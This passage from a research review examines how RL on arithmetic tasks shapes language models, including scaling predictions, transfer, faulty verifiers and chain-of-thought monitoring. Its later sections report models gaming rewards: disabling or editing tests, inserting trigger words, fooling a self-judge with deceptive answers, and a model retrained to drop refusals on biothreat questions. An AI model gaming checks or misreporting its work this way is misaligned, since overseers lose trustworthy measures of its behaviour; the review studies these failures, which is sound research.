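R(C) is the model's success rate after C hours of GPU time, R₀ is its starting rate, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point after 4,000 GPU-hours, with B = 1. It will be at 40% after 4,000 hours, 50% after 12,000, and 56% after 36,000.

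The researchers trained an 8B model on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 other problems from the same collection. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The method also worked for Llama-4 Scout, a much larger model that uses only some of its weights for each token. For that model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the results up to 45,000.

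Short runs could also show which training recipe would do better in a long run, which is useful because some recipes that lead early fall behind later. The estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02 either way across three runs of the same recipe, so smaller differences between recipes could be due to chance.

All these predictions are for the same model with more training. The curve for the 8B model doesn't predict Scout's ceiling, which was much higher, and Khatri and colleagues leave scaling laws for model size to future work. The effect of a change to the recipe can also depend on the model. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of their baseline recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. In their final recipe, it made little difference to the 8B model but still helped Scout. A developer who tested the final recipe only at 8B might have dropped a change that helped the larger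 model.

The method also needs a model that is already improving steadily. Khatri and colleagues usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run because the fits were more stable without them. A curve fitted to the plateau in the HAS programming run would have shown no sign of the jump. An average over 1,000 varied problems can also rise smoothly while the model learns particular skills in jumps.

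In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs with Qwen3-14B-Base, then continued both runs to step 350 to test the curves' predictions. The predictions were good for maths but less reliable for programming and planning, which were unlike the training problems.

They also compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one that has no ceiling and rises by the same number of points with each doubling of compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost identical, so the early results weren't enough to choose between them. After that, the run on maths problems alone stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the run on maths and programming levelled off.

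### Other model families and other tasks

Cheng and colleagues also gave Google's Gemma-3-12B the same RL training on the same maths problems as Qwen3-14B. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks, one improved while the other got worse. The model family may not explain this difference, because Qwen was a base model and Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions. Still, the comparison shows that two models of similar size can give opposite results.

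The finding that RL lowers pass@k at large k also has exceptions. Cheng and colleagues often saw this drop, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on maths raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. In competitive programming, Qwen's pass@1024 moved in opposite directions depending on whether it was trained on maths alone or on maths with 5,000 programming problems.

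The claim that RL makes a model rely on fewer approaches is better supported. The researchers sampled 16 answers from Qwen before and after RL for each of 240 questions and had a language model sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and it fell on all six benchmarks, including programming. So the narrowing seen in Easy Countdown with a 0.5B model also occurs at 14B and outside arithmetic, though less completely.

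In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time can easily be absent from 16 answers.

Cheng and colleagues attribute both gains and losses on other tasks to the strategies that training strengthens. For instance, if practice on Countdown strengthened a model's habit of trying one combination after another, that habit might help with Sudoku but hurt on a problem that needs a short proof.

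Composition also occurs outside arithmetic. Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate objects bouncing in a box. The models coped with harder problems, such as a smaller box where collisions were more frequent. They also coped when the box and the object both rotated, although only one had rotated at a time in training. They did less well as complexity increased, and worst when a problem required a different kind of insight, such as noticing that an object would bounce in a repeating pattern. This fits the Countdown results, in which models combined familiar steps in new ways, but it doesn't suggest that they can find an entirely new method.

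### From generated problems to outside benchmarks

None of this shows that practice on generated problems makes a model better at anything else. Stojanovski and colleagues tested whether it does by training two models on algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks from Reasoning Gym and measuring their scores on GSM8K and on MATH, the collection of competition problems from which MATH-500 comes.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
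|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 77.1% | 77.6% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.2% | 76.7% | 48.5% | 58.2% |

Only Qwen's 9.7-point gain on MATH is clearly larger than chance would produce. The standard errors were about 1.2 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH, so the other three gains could easily be noise. Qwen's gain on MATH may not come entirely from better mathematical ability, since another Qwen2.5 model also improved on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards.

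Skills also seemed to transfer between kinds of Reasoning Gym task. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained only on algorithmic tasks, improved from 24% to 53% in algebra and from 1% to 23% in geometry. Training on algebra raised its arithmetic score from 30% to 46%, but lowered its score on visual pattern puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%. None of these cross-category runs trained on arithmetic alone, so they don't show whether arithmetic practice improves performance on other kinds of task.

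In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 problem generators for a much wider range of tasks, including multiplication, sorting, Sudoku and integration. Each generator starts with its easiest problems and introduces harder ones whenever the model solves at least 90% of those at the current hardest level.

ProRL-1.5B-v2 had already been trained with RL for over 20,000 GPU-hours and had almost stopped improving. About 1,100 more GPU-hours of training on the 400 generators raised its average score on six maths, programming and logic benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU-hours raised it by only 0.49 points.

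That comparison favours the generators, because any fresh problems might have helped a model that had learned most of what it could from its old ones. In a fairer experiment, the researchers trained another 1.5B model, OpenThinker3, with the same setup on either the generators or DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 difficult maths problems. The model trained on the generators scored about 2 points higher on average. It did better in programming, in logic and on most of the maths benchmarks, and about equally well on AIME.

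The variety of training problems also mattered. Zeng and colleagues trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 problem generators and tested them on 50 others. All four models did better when trained on more generators, even though a single generator can supply unlimited problems. An experiment that uses only multiplication or Countdown may therefore underestimate how well RL on generated problems transfers.

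What the model learned before RL also affects transfer. Zhao and colleagues tested their 1B models on MATH-500 before and after RL on GSM8K. Models whose training text included OpenMathInstruct2 gained about 10 points, compared with 4 to 5 for those without it. OpenMathInstruct2 contains problems similar to those in MATH, so RL on easy word problems may partly have brought out knowledge that the models already had. The models' first-attempt accuracy on recent AIME problems improved little or not at all.

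### A changed rule in a card game

A common claim is that skills learned through RL transfer better than skills learned through imitation. Much of the argument goes back to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which used a card version of the game of 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt explained the new rule.

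The researchers trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL. During RL, the model could revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. With the cards described in text, the success rate under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with RL and fell to 3.4% with more SFT. In a navigation task, they replaced compass directions with instructions such as "left" and "right". On this version, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with more SFT.

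The card-game result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. RL raised the success rate by only 3.5 percentage points, and the model still failed 85% of the time under the new rule. That rule changed only the value of some cards, so the test doesn't show that the skill would transfer to a different task.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure of SFT and looked for its cause. They suspected that the models had learned to ignore the rule because it was the same in every training example. To test this, they gave the models prompts with a new rule but scored the answers by the old one. In the card game, Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as it did on ordinary problems, so it was still using the old card values.

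The solution was to vary the rule during SFT. In some examples, all the face cards counted as 8 or 9, and in others they counted as 7, 8 and 9. The models then did much better with rules they had not seen. When they were also trained on written reasoning, they matched or beat RL on the card game and a box-pushing puzzle, including on harder versions, such as the card game with five cards instead of four.

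This is good evidence that the original failure came largely from the training data. But the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same tasks, so SFT may have passed on skills that Qwen3-8B had learned through RL.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) provides the most direct test of whether arithmetic practice helps with other tasks, though it used SFT instead of RL. Ren, Wang and colleagues trained base models on long worked solutions to Countdown problems. The table shows the models' scores before and after training, with LiveCodeBench testing programming and GPQA-Diamond testing graduate-level science.

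| Base model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% → 91.5% | 14.7% → 41.7% | 37.5% → 43.8% | 44.1% → 53.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8% → 87.6% | 12.0% → 26.0% | 29.1% → 32.8% | 39.7% → 41.6% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 53.7% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 2.3% | 17.6% → 22.1% | 20.9% → 25.3% |

Countdown contains no geometry, programming or science, so Qwen3-14B probably learned something more general from it, such as checking results and going back after a mistake. InternLM2.5-20B is the largest of the three models but gained almost nothing in maths. Its science score only reached 25%, the score expected from guessing on questions with four options. Ren and colleagues conclude that a model that isn't capable enough learns only the style of the solutions. All three models also became worse at following instructions.

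The length of training can also change the conclusion. After one pass through a set of worked maths solutions, Qwen3-14B had improved greatly at maths but little or not at all on several other tasks. After eight passes, it had improved on most of them. A study that stopped after one pass could have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise.

### How widely have researchers reproduced each finding?

The table combines these results with those of earlier sections. The model sizes come from different studies, which usually also differed in task and training method, so a wide range of sizes doesn't mean that any study varied size alone.

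| Finding | Model sizes | Model families | Outside arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL makes a model rely on fewer styles or strategies | 0.15B–14B | Qwen, models trained from scratch | Yes, including programming |
| pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k falls | 0.15B–32B | Several, including Qwen and Llama | Yes, but with clear exceptions |
| Gains depend on what the model learned before RL | 0.1B–7B | Qwen, Llama, OLMo, models trained from scratch | Yes, mostly in maths |
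| Practice on short problems helps with longer ones | 0.1B–8B | Qwen, Llama, models trained from scratch | Yes, in text tasks |
| Learning stalls and then jumps | 1.5B–14B | Qwen, Nemotron | Yes, in programming |
| Balanced Countdown expressions come first | 1.5B–7B | Qwen, one Llama model | Only preliminary evidence |
| Three attention heads control verification | 3B | Qwen | No evidence |

The broad findings near the top have the most support, while those about a particular order or part of the network have the least and are the most likely to depend on details of one model.

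The arithmetic evidence depends heavily on Qwen. At least 11 of the studies in this and earlier sections used RL to train Qwen models with 7 billion weights or fewer on arithmetic. They are *TinyZero*, the Countdown blog post, Gupta's project, and the studies by Liu, Gandhi, Chen, Park, Wu, Huang, Lee, Ran-Milo and their colleagues. Of these studies, only Gandhi's and Park's also trained Llama on arithmetic. Most of the other detailed arithmetic studies used very small models that the researchers had trained themselves.

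The 11 studies used such similar models that their results are not independent confirmations. The Qwen models probably share much of their training text, so a habit learned from it, such as frequent checking, could appear in every study. The evidence for transfer to benchmarks has the same weakness, since all four models in Zeng and colleagues' test of variety are derived from Qwen.

### Testing a small-model result at a larger scale

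Suppose researchers want to know whether closely spaced problem lengths also shorten plateaus in larger models. They could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the prediction before training the larger models, in a form that could turn out to be wrong. For example, with close spacing, a model will reach 50% accuracy on the middle length in at most half as many updates as with wide gaps. The researchers should also decide in advance how long to train and which checkpoints to test.
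2. Choose problems that are equally hard for each model. Five-digit multiplication defeated Qwen2.5-1.5B but not Qwen3-4B, so using the same number of digits would have tested them at different points. It is better to match their success rates before training.
3. Change one thing at a time. To study size, train at least three sizes from one family with the same prompts, rewards and data, apart from the adjusted difficulty. To study family, compare models of similar size at the same stage, such as base models with base models.
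4. Repeat every run with several seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. Report the runs that failed as well, because a method that works only half the time is a different result from one that always works.

To claim that a skill transfers to other tasks, researchers also need a run with random rewards and a run on other data with the same amount of compute. They should also test the original model with a good prompt.

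The number of seeds needed depends on how much the runs vary. If the standard deviation across runs is 5 points, a 10-point difference equals two standard errors with two runs per condition. Park and colleagues' 7B model had a standard deviation of 17 points on right-heavy division, so the same precision would require about 23 runs per condition. With that much variation, three runs per condition could detect only a very large effect. A short pilot with a small model gives a rough idea of the variation, but larger models may vary more.

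Testing three model sizes in each of two families, with two ways of spacing the problems and three seeds, would take 36 runs. If each used as much compute as the *Mini-R1* run, about 24 GPU-hours, the total would be 864 GPU-hours. Larger models would need more, but Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 GPU-hours for each run in which they tested a single component of their recipe.

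## What does a model learn when the arithmetic reward has a flaw?

The random rewards in the experiments described earlier had no connection with correctness. A faulty verifier usually errs more regularly. It marks most answers properly but accepts some wrong ones (false positives) or rejects some right ones (false negatives). RL reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, so a wrong answer that passes every time can become the model's usual answer.

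Arithmetic suits this question because researchers can check each rollout twice. The faulty verifier supplies the reward, and an exact verifier records whether the answer is correct without affecting training. Plotting both results shows the training step at which they begin to diverge. Suppose the faulty verifier accepts 20% of answers at one checkpoint and 40% at a later one, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 60%. The reward has doubled, but the share of correct answers has fallen from 18% to 16%.

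Without the exact check, learning to exploit the flaw would look like progress. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record can't reveal the problem. They compared a case in which every accepted answer is right with one in which some are wrong. If the verifier accepts the same answers in both cases, training runs identically, so no program that sees only the prompts, answers, rewards and weights can tell the cases apart. Detecting the problem requires separate information about which answers are correct, and getting it takes very little computation in arithmetic.

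### When a wrong answer pays

Suppose a model solves 2% of problems when it tries. The verifier has a bug that makes it accept "0" on 5% of problems, although 0 is never the right answer. Always answering 0 gets an average reward of 0.05, while trying to solve the problems gets 0.02, so RL favours answering 0. If the model can solve 20% of problems, trying gets four times the reward of answering 0, and RL favours trying.

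GRPO compares answers to the same problem, but it has the same break-even point. Suppose a group contains one answer of 0 and seven real attempts. On the 5% of problems with the bug, the 0 gets a positive advantage, usually a large one. On the others it is wrong, but GRPO penalises it only if at least one of the seven attempts is right. That happens in 13% of groups at a success rate of 2%, and in 79% at 20%. If all problems are equally hard, the average advantage of the 0 is about +0.08 at a success rate of 2%, exactly zero at 5%, and about −0.32 at 20%.

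A model that starts out solving 2% of the problems it attempts may pass 5% before it often writes 0, and the reward then favors solving over writing 0. But if 99% of its rollouts already answer 0 while its success rate on the rest is still 2%, only one rollout in 5,000 contains a correct solution. At 512 rollouts per update, the model produces a correct solution about once every ten updates, which gives it little to learn from.

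Even a good model can gain from the bug if it can tell which problems have it. A model with a 20% success rate that writes 0 on those problems and tries to solve the rest would earn an average reward of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24 instead of 0.20.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) derived a similar rule in *Wrong the Same Way*. Under simplifying assumptions, a wrong answer gains on the right one roughly when the share of problems on which the verifier accepts it exceeds the share of all the model's answers that the verifier accepts. But the first share has to be weighted by how often the model gives the wrong answer on each problem. If the model above writes 0 in 10% of its answers to problems with the bug and in 0.5% of its answers to other problems, about half of its zeros earn a reward, so the relevant share is about 50% instead of 5%.

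Li and colleagues tested a flawed reward on a tiny transformer and the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Before RL, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted a different mistake on each problem, this share fell to 2.5% and the model became 97% accurate. When it accepted the same mistake on every problem, the share rose to 16% and accuracy was only 84%. In the first case, the verifier rejected each mistake on the other 63 problems, and because all problems use the same weights, this also made the mistake rarer on the one problem where it was accepted. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own parameters.

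The 16% is an average of ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, so it isn't clear evidence that the mistake became more common. At a higher learning rate, the mistake became more common in all ten runs.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built several faults into an exact verifier. They used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems, with one attempt at each.

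| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

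Random errors did fairly little harm. If the verifier accepts half of all wrong answers at random, a wrong answer earns 0.5 on average and a right one still earns 1. The model can't influence which wrong answers are accepted, so it can only earn more by being right more often. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives ways to correct the updates for such errors when their rates are known.

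A model can learn to trigger a verifier's errors when those errors follow a rule. With a verifier that accepted roughly correct answers, nearly every wrong answer earned a reward by about step 50. Almost every group then contained only rewarded rollouts, so training stalled.

The two trigger words had different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. With "Certainly", the model started with the word and then worked through the problem mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote something like a Python program and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. After this training, Qwen solved 4% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 86% before.

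Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo with dozens of three-token triggers, one per run. Triggers that were common before training and appeared mostly in wrong answers caused a collapse. Those that appeared mostly in right answers usually caused a plateau. Rare triggers associated with wrong answers tended to disappear during training and did no harm.

The verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how much its flaw harms training. A verifier that accepted inaccurate answers on only one side of the right one initially accepted fewer wrong answers than a verifier that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. When "python" earned a reward only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so the same fault had no effect on it.

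The main results held across three seeds and in a 32B model. Using the exact verifier at every tenth step prevented most of the damage from the faults that caused plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

The same thing can happen outside arithmetic. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain decisions made by access-control rules. One faulty verifier didn't penalise irrelevant reasons, so the model listed more of them. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

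### A model that marks its own answers

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown and used a fixed copy of the same model as the judge. The judge received the numbers, the target and the proposed answer, but not the reasoning, and had to reply "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers tried four prompts for the judge and measured its mistakes with an exact verifier.

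At first, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers with every prompt. Later in training, it accepted many more of them with the three less explicit prompts. The judge's average reward moved away from the true success rate, and the models did poorly when tested. Since the judge's weights never changed, the difference must have come from the answers. The models had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, using deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. Testing the judge on the original model's answers would have missed this problem, because that model rarely wrote such answers.

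With the most explicit prompt, the judge remained reliable. The reward curve looked much like the one from a run with the exact verifier. Both models improved by about 20%, and their answers grew longer at similar rates.

A model can learn from its own judgements when checking is much easier than solving, as in Countdown. But Simonds and colleagues revised the prompt to reduce false positives, and they needed the exact verifier to see which prompts failed. On a task without an exact verifier, a rising reward would have looked equally good with all four prompts.

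The judge was less accurate on calculus problems, with false-positive and false-negative rates of about 10% each, but the model still improved. Longer runs may be less stable. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run that rewarded answers for agreeing with the model's majority answer. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

### Changing the problem instead of solving it

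*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives models a loophole like those in real programming tasks. The model receives one file with the numbers and the target and another with the test that checks its solution, and it can edit both. It earns the reward whenever the test passes, whether it solves the problem, replaces the target with an easier one, or makes the test accept everything. A separate check against the original problem, not used in training, shows which answers are real solutions.

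An edit of this kind always earns the reward, so a model that sometimes fails at Countdown would earn more on average by making the edit than by trying to solve the problem. Yet only two of eight models learned to do it through RL alone. The other six got better at Countdown instead, presumably because they rarely or never tried such an edit, which left RL nothing to reinforce.

The researchers then trained the remaining models on about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini before RL. They kept every answer that passed the test, including about 190 (1.2%) obtained by cheating. After the same RL as before, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its answers. Qwen3-8B also cheated most of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B almost never did. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the o4-mini data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated during RL and solved about 78% of problems.

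The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without examples, changed the target to a number it could reach.

Some of this carried over to ordinary programming problems. Among solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, the share that a language model classified as cheating rose from 3% to 38% after both stages of training. Cheating here meant copying expected outputs from those tests or returning fixed values to pass them, which is a different trick from disabling the test. Khalifa and colleagues therefore suggest that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit rewards.

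### Can a probe give an early warning?

If a model's hidden states showed that it was about to exploit a bug, a linear probe might detect this before the reward curves diverge. In 2026, one researcher tested this idea with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on a task of adding and subtracting several numbers. The researcher planted a bug in the verifier so that it also accepted the result of treating every minus as a plus. For 25 − 12 − 18, it accepted 55 as well as the correct answer, −5.

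At first, the bug had no effect because the model never gave an answer that triggered it. The researcher then made the exploit easier to find by printing the wrong answer in the prompt as the result of "a previous attempt", adding an example of copying it, and lengthening the sums to eight numbers. Within about five training steps, true accuracy fell from 64% to zero, and the model copied the printed number every time.

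A probe on the model's hidden states while it wrote the answer distinguished exploits from ordinary answers with an AUROC of 0.998. But the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, because turning minuses into pluses makes the result larger. Comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every exploit. Before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUROC was 0.565, little better than guessing.

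The researcher also tried to produce an exploit that was harder to spot, by requiring several lines of working that the verifier didn't check. The model could have written false working and ended with the printed number, but it almost never did. It learned to do the sums instead, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. Only the crude exploit appeared, so the experiment couldn't show whether a probe helps with subtler ones.

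This small study used one 0.5B model and one run per condition, and the exploit appeared only after the prompt had nearly revealed it. Probes could be more useful where no easy check exists. *Checking the Checkers* also reports that Wu and Tang used hidden states differently. They found a direction associated with shortcuts and reduced the advantage of rollouts that scored high on it. In a programming task where Phi-4-mini could overwrite its own evaluator, this cut reward hacking from 99.9% to 24.9%, but the model still solved only 12% of the problems.

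### Incentive or intention?

Reward and chance are enough to explain most of these exploits. The model happens to write something that gets more reward than its other answers, and RL makes it more common. This doesn't require any knowledge of the verifier's flaw. In the "python" runs, the model had no access to the verifier and adopted a habit that had begun to increase its reward, much as other models settled into the format-only shortcut. Khalifa and colleagues likewise argue that reward hacking requires only a loophole, not a hidden agenda.

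It is harder to tell whether a model would look for a flaw on purpose. Counting exploits after many updates can't show this, because reinforcement would produce them either way. The model's first encounter with the flaw is more informative, since that run can't yet have rewarded the exploit. *Countdown-Code* reports that o4-mini, which had not been trained on the task, sometimes changed the test when it couldn't find a solution. That looks more deliberate than repeating a word that happened to earn reward, but OpenAI had already trained o4-mini with RL, and similar tricks may have earned rewards then.

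## What do these experiments tell us about capabilities that matter for safety?

Skill at multiplication does not make a model dangerous. Safety researchers worry about abilities such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon, and arithmetic experiments can help predict how models acquire these abilities only if the dangerous tasks share the properties the prediction depends on. A prediction may depend on a program being able to score every attempt exactly, on the model already having the component skills, or on difficulty rising in small steps. Long multiplication meets all three conditions, but cyberattacks and laboratory work may not.

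### Sudden or gradual?

The theory behind the multiplication plateaus suggests how evaluators could predict a jump in capability. Success on long problems stays near zero while the individual steps improve, so testing the steps gives an earlier warning than testing whole problems. Suppose a cyberattack has ten stages that must all succeed, and a model completes each stage half the time. It completes the whole attack about once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who tries the whole attack 20 times will almost certainly see only failures, while tests of single stages will show how much progress the model has made.

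This calculation assumes that one failure ruins the whole attempt, as one wrong digit ruins a product. If each stage succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 11% of the time. But an attacker can often see that a stage has failed and try it again. With one retry per stage, the success rate rises to 96% for each stage and 66% for the whole attack. Tests of individual stages that don't measure recovery from failure could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

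Failures at different stages may also have the same cause. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can now download, to be as good as possible at hacking exercises. Most of the model's failures had little to do with cybersecurity. It misjudged how long its tools could run, wasted time on slow commands and gave up on promising approaches too early. If one such weakness causes failures at every stage, fixing it would improve them all at once, and hacking ability could jump without any training in hacking.

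The training method also affects whether difficulty rises in small steps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses an artificial task in which a model almost never gets a long answer right by chance. The model succeeds often when it is given most of a worked solution and has to write only the last step. A model may therefore quickly learn an ability that seems out of reach with a different training method.

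None of the arithmetic studies tests whether cyber skills improve in small, independent steps. Wallace and colleagues used exercises at several levels, from high-school competitions to simulated networks, which no model could get through without hints. But they mainly compared models before and after training. A proper test would measure success on each stage of an attack at every checkpoint and use those results to predict when whole attacks begin to succeed.

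### Abilities that a test missed

An evaluation can also miss an ability that the model has, which researchers call under-elicitation. Arithmetic gives good reason to worry about this, because a few hundred RL updates can turn a rare success into the usual result in Countdown and multiplication. As explained earlier, a success can be too rare to show up in 100 attempts and still be common enough for RL to reinforce.

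Wallace and colleagues tested this before OpenAI released gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had expert staff and could spend millions of dollars on further training. They used RL to make the model comply with harmful requests, then trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser and, separately, trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

Biology scores rose substantially on many tests. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model outscored human experts. An evaluator who tested only the released model would have missed this ability. But the researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and having a browser, so it isn't closely comparable to a model getting better at multiplication through practice.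 The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had created training data for that skill.

In cybersecurity, the score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. The arithmetic results would have suggested a larger gain, because in arithmetic RL can usually improve a model a lot when it does much better with hundreds of attempts than with one. The researchers extrapolated that the model would solve 75% of the cybersecurity exercises at least once given 367 attempts at each.

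RL may have failed to close the gap for several reasons. Developers had already trained gpt-oss extensively with RL, whereas many arithmetic studies start from base models. The 264 exercises are also few compared with the tens of thousands of problems in a typical Countdown run. Practice at hacking may also do little to fix weaknesses such as poor time management. The experiment can't separate these reasons. It also covers only one model from 2025, which was weaker than OpenAI's o3, so a stronger model might gain more.

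The starting model has a large effect in short runs generally. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents prepare a model for RL, and every prepared model then goes through the same RL stage of up to five hours. Reward rose mainly in models that started low, such as the original base model, which went from 0.002 to 0.131. In models that already answered in the expected format, including the best three, reward stayed flat or fell. A flat result after a short run is therefore weak evidence that longer training would not raise reward.

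In biology, it also matters whether the model has the component skills, since many of them are facts that RL can't easily supply. OpenAI roughly halved several biological datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining text and filtered out some dangerous material. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose biological data hadn't been halved, so the halving doesn't seem to have removed much that the tests required.

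Exact scoring is also a problem, because a program can't determine whether someone would succeed in a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues trained on stand-ins, such as multiple-choice questions and protocols into which another model had inserted errors. RL can improve a model's score on these without making it as much more useful to a novice in a laboratory.

### Does the chain of thought still do anything?

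Many safety plans rely on people or programs reading a model's chain of thought to see what it is doing. RL with a reward for the final answer could undermine this. It reinforces everything in a successful rollout, including text that didn't help. A model may also need its written steps at first, then learn to find the answer without them but keep writing them because the reward doesn't penalize the extra text. Some researchers call this leftover text vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that an animal no longer uses.

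The best test comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks, one at a time. To see whether the chain of thought mattered, they cut it off after k tokens, forced the model to answer, and measured how likely it was to give its original answer. Their score is

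CIR = average over all k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. pₖ is the probability of the original answer after k tokens of the reasoning chain, and p_T is its probability after the whole chain. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. CIR is zero if the model would give the same answer without any reasoning, and high if the answer becomes likely only at the very end of the chain.

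CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 ended below 0.1. A second score measured whether another language model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone, without the question. It fell on 17 tasks.

Yu and colleagues then trained new models to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended up low, these models were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the ones that wrote out their reasoning. On the other tasks, the models that wrote out their reasoning were 18 points more accurate. So where CIR was low, the written reasoning contributed little to what the model learned.

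Arithmetic tasks appeared in both groups. CIR rose on hard competition maths, from 0.23 to 0.51, and in Countdown, where the model has to search and often doesn't know the answer until the end. It ended close to zero in bitwise arithmetic, which works on the binary digits of numbers. The difference seems to depend on whether the model can find the answer without writing anything down.

But reasoning could have helped even on tasks with low scores. For eight of these tasks, the researchers fine-tuned a model before RL on the reasoning, but not the answers, from 64 or 512 solutions by o3-mini. After RL, CIR reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples, and accuracy rose from about 30% to 50% or more. RL alone had apparently led the model to a shortcut because it lacked a better way to reason.

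CIR can also understate how much a model relies on its written reasoning. If a model works out the answer in the first half of its text and spends the second half checking it, its score is only about half the maximum, even if it needed every step of the first half. *Drop the Act* (2026) calls text written after the model has worked out its answer "reasoning theater" and uses a probe to find it in solutions to GSM8K problems. Some of that text may still be useful, since a check can catch a mistake.

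These results only partly support the idea of vestigial reasoning, which requires text that once mattered and that the model kept writing after it stopped mattering. In many of Yu and colleagues' tasks, the text changed into a vague plan. In a Llama run on Futoshiki, a number puzzle, the model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", which is a phrase from its instructions and not a remnant of earlier reasoning. A direct test would delete the same kind of step at successive checkpoints to see whether the step loses its effect while the model keeps writing it.

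*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) compared checkpoints taken every 50 training iterations on maths and programming tasks. Answers became more accurate while less of the reasoning was correct. But reasoning counted as correct only if it skipped no steps, so a model that simply wrote out fewer steps would also have scored worse on reasoning.

Other studies found sounder reasoning. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a model was trained on logic problems with a reward only for the final answer. Of the roughly 89,000 steps it wrote in 1,768 correct solutions, 94.6% were valid. But in about one in ten solutions, the earlier steps didn't establish the final answer. Even valid steps may not be the ones the model used to reach its answer.

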